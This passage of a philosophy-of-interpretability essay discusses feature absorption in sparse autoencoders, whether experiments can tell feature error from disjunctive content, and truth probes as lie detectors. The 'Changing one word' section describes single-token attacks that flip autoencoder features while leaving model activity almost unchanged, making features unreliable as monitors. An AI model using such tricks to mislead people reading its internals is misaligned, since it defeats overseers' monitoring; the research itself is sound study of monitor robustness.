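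Chanin and colleagues checked that this mattered by setting each active feature to zero in turn and measuring the score for "S" minus the average score for the other letters. Removing the "short" feature lowered this difference by more than 6, while removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. Removing the "short" feature had no significant effect once they had taken out the part of it that pointed along the S direction.

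They call this *feature absorption*, and it follows from the autoencoder's loss. Suppose the model stores "starts with S" along a direction s and "is the word 'short'" along a direction h, where s and h are perpendicular unit vectors. Ignoring everything else about the two words, its activations are s for "sand" and s + h for "short". The autoencoder could use one feature for each direction. Or it could give the S feature the encoder weights s − h, which keep it from firing on "short", and give the "short" feature the decoder direction h + s, which restores the missing s.

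| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| S feature on "sand" | 1 | 1 |
| S feature on "short" | 1 | 0 |
| "Short" feature on "short" | 1 | 1 |
| Copy of the activations for "short" | s + h | s + h |
| Activity cost for "short", Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖ | 2 | about 1.41 |

Both versions reproduce the model's activations perfectly, but absorption incurs a smaller penalty, so training favours it. Chanin and colleagues prove this for a simpler penalty that ignores the lengths of the directions, which absorption reduces from 2 to 1. They also trained an autoencoder on artificial data with four known features at right angles. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, it learned a feature with a hole like the one at "short". Interference can't explain this hole, because the artificial features didn't overlap, and neither can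 a language model, because the experiment didn't use one.

The team found absorption in every language-model autoencoder it tested, including hundreds released by other researchers. Absorption was more common when the autoencoder had more features or allowed fewer of them to be active. The team thinks its measure probably understates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main feature does not fire at all and one other feature clearly takes over.

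"Starts with S, except in 'short'" describes when the S feature fires more accurately than "starts with S" does. But it would be a misleading description of the language model, which stores the first letter of "short" along much the same direction as it does for other words. The exception exists only in how the autoencoder divides up the model's activity.

It isn't clear that the autoencoder has made an error by the standard of its training either. Training selected the S feature because it helped to reconstruct the model's activations with few active features, and not firing on "short" serves the same purpose. If a feature's function comes from how it helped in training, the S feature isn't malfunctioning here. It fails only if we expect it to detect words that start with S, which researchers want it to do but the training loss didn't require.

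Absorption also complicates the evidential reading. In another experiment with artificial data, the main property varied slightly in strength. When that property and the more specific one were both present at a full strength of 1.00, the main feature fired at only 0.22, because the more specific feature had absorbed most of the main property. Someone who read activation as confidence would conclude that the main property was probably absent or barely present. So even if a language model does represent weak evidence with weak activity, an SAE feature may fire weakly because of absorption instead.

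One possible remedy that Chanin and colleagues suggest is to train a second autoencoder on the directions that the first one found, which can break an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A simpler one is to use linear probes, which identified first letters better than the features of any autoencoder they tested. But researchers have to know which concept they are looking for before they can train a probe, and a probe can find information that the model never uses.

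### Changing one word

An attacker can exploit the gap between the model and the autoencoder. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and a Llama 3 model by replacing a single token in a text or adding one at the end. In some attacks, they tried to switch one chosen feature on or off. In others, they tried to change the whole set of active features or make it resemble the set for an unrelated text.

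Li and colleagues measured resemblance by the share of the most active features that two texts had in common. They chose pairs with little initial overlap, below 0.30 for most of the models. For example, they might pair a business headline with a sports headline and search for the one token that made the first headline's features overlap most with the second's. In one case, a single replacement doubled the overlap. Most kinds of attack worked, and they report that the attacks didn't notably affect the language model's own activations.

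This can happen because of how the autoencoders decide which features count as active. The Gemma 2 autoencoders set a feature to zero unless its reading passes a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a reading of 0.99 becomes 0 while a reading of 1.01 stays at 1.01, so a tiny change in the model can make a feature jump from 0 to about 1. The Llama 3 autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the largest readings, so a small change can replace one active feature with another.

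When the list of features changes a lot but the model's activity stays almost the same, that suggests the problem is in the autoencoder. The attack on the bird-head neuron was different because that neuron was part of the image classifier, and later layers used its activation. A language model's later layers don't use the autoencoder's features, so an attack can mislead people reading the labels while barely changing the model's activity. Li and colleagues conclude that SAE features may be unsuitable for monitoring a model unless researchers can make them more stable.

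I don't think this completely rules out an error in the model. A change can be small compared with all of the model's activity and still be large for one concept. Suppose that the activation vector has a magnitude of 100 and an attack adds 5 in a direction at right angles to it. The old and new vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.999, but the activity along that direction has gone from 0 to 5, which might be enough to affect later layers. To find out where the error lies, we have to check whether the later layers respond to the change.

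The attack may also change what the texts mean. Li and colleagues assume that a small edit changes the meaning only slightly. This is often true, but replacing "open" with "closed" reverses the meaning of a short sentence about a bridge. Some of their texts had only five to ten tokens, so one replacement could change much of what the text was about. Some of the newly active features might then be correct for the edited text.

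### Does everything a model computes have a name?

Even a perfect autoencoder might find features that don't represent anything we could label. Some interpretability researchers criticise what they call the *strong feature hypothesis*, the view that a model computes only by operating on directions that each represent one understandable thing. They accept that models store many concepts as directions but doubt that all of a model's computation works this way.

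A computer program that repeats a step five times keeps a count, and the count doesn't represent anything in the program's input. A language model might similarly keep track of how many steps it has taken towards an answer. Suppose a feature tracks these steps both when the model works out who someone's great-grandmother is and when it solves an equation. A researcher who saw only the examples where the feature fires most strongly might label it "family trees" and treat its firing on the equation as an error. The label "family tree or equation" would fit the firings better, but it still wouldn't describe what the feature represents. We can describe the feature's role only by explaining the calculation.

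Some knowledge may not belong to any particular part of the model. A chess program can rank one move above another because it has searched thousands of continuations, without any internal state that represents why the move is better. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of representation tacit. He argued that representation can't all be explicit, because a system that looked up a rule for everything it did would also need a rule for using each rule. If a language model's knowledge is partly tacit, the model can follow a rule even though no feature fires for that rule.

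An autoencoder may also find features that the model doesn't have. For example, a model might store three colours and three shapes along six directions. An autoencoder with enough features could instead use nine, one for each combination, such as red circles or blue squares. This would lower its sparsity penalty from 2 to about 1.41 for every coloured shape, just as absorption does. All nine labels could be accurate and still give the wrong impression of how the model works.

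Supporters of feature-finding can reasonably reply that the features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for errors in code changed the model's output in ways that fitted their labels, though nobody had used the output to find them. Bricken and colleagues also trained a second language model from different random starting weights, and its autoencoder had an Arabic-script feature whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the first model's Arabic-script feature. They take results like this to suggest that features exist beyond individual models, but they don't claim to know whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description. The two models learned from the same data, so part of the agreement could come from patterns in the text.

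It's also hard to prove that a feature has no nameable content. A feature that looks meaningless might stand for a concept that people lack, as Boge suggests some features of image classifiers do. But researchers don't need the strong hypothesis to study particular features, because the Arabic-script feature can represent Arabic script even if a neighboring feature is only a step in a calculation.

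## Can an experiment decide between error and a disjunctive concept?

Two networks can contain horse features that fire on exactly the same images but use those features differently. The later layers of one may treat every firing as a sign of a horse, while those of the other may check for horns before identifying the animal. We can't distinguish the networks by recording when the features fire, but we might by switching the feature off in each and observing how the output changes. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) develops this idea into a test for whether part of a network misrepresents its input.

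### Information, use and the possibility of error

Harding divides a network at some layer. The upstream part turns an input s into a list of activations, h(s), and the downstream part turns h(s) into an output. The network performs a task, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. She proposes that the activations represent a property if they meet three criteria.

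1. The activations carry information about the property.
2. The network uses that information to perform the task.
3. The activations for a particular input could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Many philosophers already accept these conditions, and she intends followers of both Millikan and Neander to be able to use them. She doesn't present them as a new theory of content or as strictly necessary and sufficient.

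To check the first criterion, researchers train a probe, the kind of classifier that identified the first letters of words in language models. Given h(s), it assigns a probability to each possible label, such as "horse" and "not a horse". The probe is successful if its average loss on inputs that researchers kept out of its training is below a chosen threshold. A good probe puts a lower limit on the mutual information between the activations and the property:

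information ≥ H(Z) − average loss of the probe,

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activations. If half the images show horses, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about horses.

But a probe can find information that the network's later layers never use, such as the time of day in a horse classifier. The second and third criteria therefore need experiments that change the activations.

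### Removing information and correcting it

Harding's "ablate" intervention tests whether a network uses information about a property. It changes h(s) so that probes for the property become less certain, as measured by the entropy of their predictions. If the output then gets worse, the network was using that information.

The intervention should change only the property being tested, so Harding requires probes for every other property to give nearly the same predictions before and after it. Otherwise, an experimenter who tries to remove information about nouns might scramble the model's representation of the whole sentence, and the output would get worse because of that damage rather than the loss of noun information.

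The output also has to get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If the intervention makes it choose each word 50% of the time, the model was probably using information about whether the subject was singular. If the model switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, the intervention changed something about tense instead.

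The "correct" intervention tests for misrepresentation by moving the probes' predictions towards the true label, again without disturbing other properties. If the output improves in a way that fits the property, the original activations misrepresented it.

Harding gives a hypothetical example in which a version of BERT, trained further to judge whether sentences are grammatical, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." One possible explanation is that BERT treats "waltzes" as a verb, as in "she waltzes", when it is a noun here.

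1. Train probes to read a word's part of speech from the activations in some layer.
2. Check what the probes predict for "waltzes". Suppose they give "verb" 90% and "noun" 10%.
3. Change the activations until the probes give "noun" 90%, while probes for other properties stay about the same.
4. Let the later layers finish the calculation.

If BERT now gives a higher probability to "grammatical", that supports the explanation for this layer. If the probability stays the same, either the layer didn't misrepresent the word or the mistake didn't affect BERT's output.

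A simpler method would be to copy in the activations from a similar sentence that BERT gets right, such as one about jigs. Harding objects that this assumes BERT has represented "jigs" correctly, which is the kind of thing we wanted to find out. The method also tests what would happen if BERT had the activations of a different sentence, which may differ from what would happen if it represented this sentence correctly.

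### Switching off the horse feature

To apply the test to the horse feature, let R be 1 when the feature fires and 0 when it doesn't, and let H be 1 when another feature detects horns. A photograph of a cow at night gives R = H = 1. The later layers calculate scores for "horse" and "cow", the score for "other" is always 0, and the network converts the three scores into probabilities in the usual way. The table shows two invented networks with the same R and H.

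| How the later layers use R | "Horse" score | "Cow" score | Probability of "cow" with R on | With R off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a sign of a horse | 3R | 2H | 26% | 79% |
| As a sign of either animal | max(0, 3R − 3H) | 2R + H | 91% | 58% |

In the first network, switching the feature off corrects the answer, as we would expect if the feature means "horse" and misrepresents the cow. In the second network, the feature raises the scores for both "horse" and "cow", and the network uses the horns to tell the two animals apart. Switching the feature off deprives this network of evidence it was using correctly, as we would expect if the feature means "horse or cow at night".

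Our imagined classifier's training set had no cows at night, so nothing in training would have favoured the second arrangement. A network trained on many labelled images of cows at night could well have developed it.

The result also depends on the task. The next table gives the predictions for a photograph of a cow at night when an experimenter switches the feature off.

| Task | If the feature means "horse" | If it means "horse or cow at night" |
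|---|---|---|
| Name the animal | The output improves, because the later layers stop treating the cow as a horse | The output gets worse, because the later layers lose evidence of a cow |
| Say whether there is a farm animal | The output gets worse, because a false "horse" was leading to the right answer | The output gets worse, because a true "horse or cow" was leading to the right answer |
| Say whether the picture was taken indoors, in a network that ignores animals for this purpose | No change | No change |

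We can't use the farm-animal task to distinguish error from a broader concept, because an error can still produce the right answer. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse and concludes that there is a farm animal in the field has reached a true conclusion from a false belief. A drop in performance shows that the network was using the feature, but it is equally compatible with both explanations. Correcting the feature wouldn't help either, because the network would give the same answer if its internal classification changed from "horse" to "cow". Harding accepts that misrepresentation will usually, but not always, make the output worse.

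Harding's test avoids one problem with the proposal that a firing is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions. Under that proposal, the feature's firing on a patched horse counts as mistaken if later layers predict a plain coat. On her test, the feature already has the true label for "horse", so there is nothing in it to correct, and we have to look for the error elsewhere.

### What the experimenter has to assume

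The experimenter has to choose the task before running this test. Harding deliberately stipulates it so that she can study what a model represents without first settling whether its states have meanings independently of people. Baker and colleagues illustrate why this choice matters with a hypothetical face-sensitive brain area that responds to an electrical outlet exactly as it does to a face. The area correctly represents "face or outlet" if we consider only the information it carries, but it misrepresents the outlet if we assume that its task is to identify other people. They point out that finding useful information in the area can't settle a disagreement over which task to assume.

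The experimenter also chooses which properties to test. If she tests only "horse" and "horse or cow at night", she will miss the possibility that the feature responds to a four-legged outline with no visible patches. If it did so in the first invented network, it would be correct about the cow at night, which has such an outline, and the error would be in the later layers, which treat the outline as a sign of a horse. Switching the feature off would still improve the answer, so an improvement shows that something went wrong at or after the feature, but not necessarily in the feature itself. Baker and colleagues call such a failure "misuse" and count it as another kind of misrepresentation. For example, someone wearing glasses that shift the visual scene sideways will at first reach to the wrong place, even though the visual system has preserved most of the information about where things are.

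Harding's requirement that an intervention leave other properties alone creates a further problem. Turning R off on the night cow changes what a probe would predict about "horse", but it may also change what a probe would predict about "horse or cow at night". If R is the only activity that carries information about either property, no intervention can correct the first without changing the second. Harding suggests that when researchers can't separate two correlated properties, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. A whole layer gives experimenters more options than a single feature, because they can change several activations together and look for inputs that have only one of the two properties.

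Researchers also need to keep the activations within a normal range. Suppose every training photograph of a large animal activated either the horse feature or a feature for cows by day. If an experimenter switches off the horse feature on a photograph of a cow at night, neither feature is active, and the later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training. A strange output might then be caused by that unusual combination and be little evidence of what the feature meant. Researchers can reduce this risk by making the smallest change that works and comparing it with random changes of the same size. If a random change disrupts the output as much, the disruption isn't good evidence of what the horse feature represents.

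An error can also disappear before it reaches the output. Suppose the later layers calculate "horse" as max(0, 3R − 3H) and "cow" as 2H. The horns then cancel the horse feature, and the probability of "cow" is 79% whether R is on or off. The feature might have misrepresented the cow and a later layer corrected the mistake, or it might have correctly represented "horse or cow at night" and a later layer separated the two cases. Harding suggests checking the effect on the next layer as well as on the final output. In this example, we would look at the activity between the feature and the point where the horns cancel it. But if that activity has no other effect before it is cancelled, we may find no use of the feature that favours either reading.

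### Probes for truth

Researchers have faced the same problem with a more ambitious label, "true". If a language model contained a direction that stood for truth, people could detect lies by comparing it with the model's answers. Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using the activations the statements produced. Burns and colleagues looked for a similar signal without using labeled examples.

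Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways. For example, a probe that separated true from false ordinary statements did not work on statements containing "not". A short version on LessWrong, *still no lie detector for llms*, gives the model as LLaMA 30b.

Suppose a direction is active whenever a sentence pairs a place with the right country, whatever the rest of the sentence says. It would be active on "Paris is in France", which is true, and inactive on "Paris is in Japan", which is false, so it would look like a perfect truth direction. But it would also be active on "Paris is not in France", which is false, and inactive on "Paris is not in Japan", which is true. We could say that the direction represents truth and makes errors on negated sentences, or that it represents a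 match between place and country and is right about all four sentences. A researcher who had used only sentences without "not" would have no evidence for choosing between these labels.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that the failures came more from the models than from the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on ordinary statements about six topics, such as cities and inventors, and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and they counted anything higher as success.

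| Model | Topics on which the probes carried over to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, with or without chat training | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, with or without chat or instruction training | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The pattern suggests that larger and better models represent truth more consistently. Since the same probes worked on some models and failed on others, the probes can't be the only cause of the failures. But a score just above 0.5 is a very low threshold for success. A probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would pass even though it ranked the false statement above the true one 45% of the time.

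Bao and colleagues also tried their probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. The AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes were finding something the model had learned. It still might not have been truth, because a direction for matching words would also depend on training and separate ordinary true statements from false ones.

An intervention could help here. Suppose the direction is active on "Paris is not in France" and the model wrongly says the sentence is true. If turning the direction down corrects the answer without changing the model's other information, that supports the error reading. Now suppose the model answers correctly by combining the direction with the word "not". If turning the direction down makes the answer worse, the direction was probably supplying correct information about Paris and France.

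Williams and colleagues describe how the criticism changed later experiments. Levinstein and Herrmann had argued that a state isn't a belief unless the model uses it in a way that fits its content. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets to address the failures of generalisation, and intervened on the activations to test whether these affected the output appropriately. In a follow-up, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four requirements that a state can meet to varying degrees. They allow that nothing in a language model may meet these requirements, and think that describing the model as having beliefs would then probably not be very useful.

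The choice of labels can also mislead, because a probe with only two classes must classify every input as true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) identifies three flawed assumptions in existing methods and proposes a probe with more than two classes.

### Would a better theory settle the matter?

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts most theories of content by two principles. On the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions. On the use principle, it represents roughly what the processing and behaviour it drives are directed at. Probes provide evidence about what a state correlates with, and interventions provide evidence about how it is used.

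He gives an example where a probe and an intervention agree. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes to read the position of the pieces from its activations. When they changed the activity for a black piece on one square to the activity for a white piece, the network made moves that suited a white piece. Together, the probe and the intervention are good evidence that the activity represents the board, and better evidence than either would be alone.

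Chalmers thinks the information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. The use principle works better for those, but it often leaves the content indeterminate. Combining the two rules out many labels for the horse feature, such as "aeroplane", but not always the broad label "horse or cow at night". The feature carries more information about "horse or cow at night" than about "horse", and in the farm-animal task its use fits both.

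Requiring that error be possible doesn't settle whether a feature means "horse" or "horse or cow at night". Chalmers regards the possibility of error as a condition that a good theory of content must satisfy, not as something that determines the content. A feature that means "horse or cow at night" can also misrepresent, for example by firing on a haystack. So the requirement excludes a label that covers every firing, but it doesn't exclude every disjunctive label.

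Chalmers notes that, on the most popular theories of content, what a state represents depends partly on the network's environment, so interventions on the network alone may not settle what the state represents. He suggests that researchers could include facts about the environment in their evidence, or look for a narrower kind of content that depends only on the network's internal states.

### If no test separates the readings

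We could conclude that the feature's content is indeterminate. It would definitely not mean "aeroplane", but there would be no fact about whether it means "horse" or "horse or cow at night". Similarly, a small child who has learned the word "dog" from the family pets may have no settled view about whether it applies to wolves.

The main objection is that a failed test may only show that we haven't found the right test. A network that names farm animals might treat horses and cows differently on some other task, and an experimenter who never tried that task would wrongly conclude that the content is indeterminate. Indeterminate content would also be awkward because it would then be indeterminate whether the network made a mistake about the cow, even if we knew every weight and every training image.

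On a more deflationary view, a feature's label is shorthand for predictions. Calling something a horse feature means predicting that it will fire on horses, that turning it up will make the network respond as if there were a horse, and that turning it off will make the network's answers about horses worse. The researcher can list exceptions, such as "also fires on cows at night, where turning it off improves the answer". On this view, two people who agree on all these predictions also agree on what the feature represents.

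This is attractive because each prediction can be tested, but a complete list of predictions isn't an explanation. Chalmers similarly argues that a purely algorithmic account of an AI system might predict everything the system does and still miss generalisations and fail to explain why the system did it. "The network took the cow for a horse" explains the wrong label, the wrong caption and the wrong drawing together. If we replace it with three separate predictions, we lose the reason they go together. A supporter could reply that the reason is the feature's causal role, and that "took the cow for a horse" is just a convenient name for that role.

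Other philosophers hold that we assign content for the sake of an explanation. According to Frances Egan, a computational theory of part of the brain specifies the mathematical function that part calculates. Scientists then describe its states as standing for edges or prey to connect the calculation with the ability they want to explain. Harding says that her approach, which puts experimental tests before any particular theory of content, could count as a kind of "representational pragmatism", a term she associates with Rosa Cao. Cao also worked with Baker and others on the comparison of different concepts of representation. That work treats the concepts as tools for different research projects, and no single concept has to be the correct one.

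On this view, an engineer explaining why a classifier gave the wrong label can call the horse feature mistaken, while one explaining how a car avoids large animals can call it correct. But this seems to make error a fact about the engineers. If a car doesn't respond to a cow because its network misidentified the cow as a horse standing safely in a field, we would like that explanation to be true whether or not anybody asks for it. Pragmatists can answer that the results of the interventions, such as whether switching off the feature improves the output, don't depend on anyone's interests. Our interests determine only which of those results we summarise with the word "horse".

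Pluralists go further and say that several descriptions can be right at once. Williams and colleagues defend this view about how to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the true level, and interpretability researchers may similarly need one division to control a model's output and another to detect deception. Their argument is about parts, but we could extend it to contents. Chalmers also calls himself an explanatory pluralist, but he means that a system can have several useful explanations, which doesn't imply that a state has several contents.

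The obvious worry about extending pluralism to content is that the descriptions seem to conflict, since a firing on a cow can't be both true and false. Pluralists can avoid the contradiction by saying that the firing is false as a contribution to naming the animal and true as a contribution to spotting farm animals. But then it is less clear that the firing has two contents. It might just be one state that helps with one task and harms another, as a loud alarm wakes people in a fire and disturbs their sleep when there isn't one.

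### Retrain the detector or rewrite the label?

Suppose a company uses our classifier in a roadside camera that warns drivers about animals, and its engineers notice that the horse feature fires on cows at night. To decide what to do, they need to know how the later layers use the feature, but they don't need a complete theory of content.

If the camera displays "horse ahead" for a cow, and switching the feature off corrects the message, retraining is sensible. The engineers can add photographs of cows at night with the label "cow". Renaming the feature "horse or cow at night" would make their notes more accurate, but drivers would still see the wrong message.

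If the later layers use the feature together with the horns to recognise cows, the engineers should rewrite the label rather than retrain the feature to ignore cows. In the second invented network, the probability of the right answer fell from 91% to 58% without the feature.

If the sign only ever shows "large animal ahead", the drivers don't need either repair. The label still matters to anyone who reuses the feature. In the invented set of images, the feature fired on 95% of horses and 90% of night cows. Suppose another team uses it to count horses on a road where 10 horses and 40 cows pass at night. It would fire on about 9.5 horses and 36 cows, so only 21% of those firings would be on horses. That team needs to know about the cows whether or not the firings are errors, and a note beside the label would be enough.
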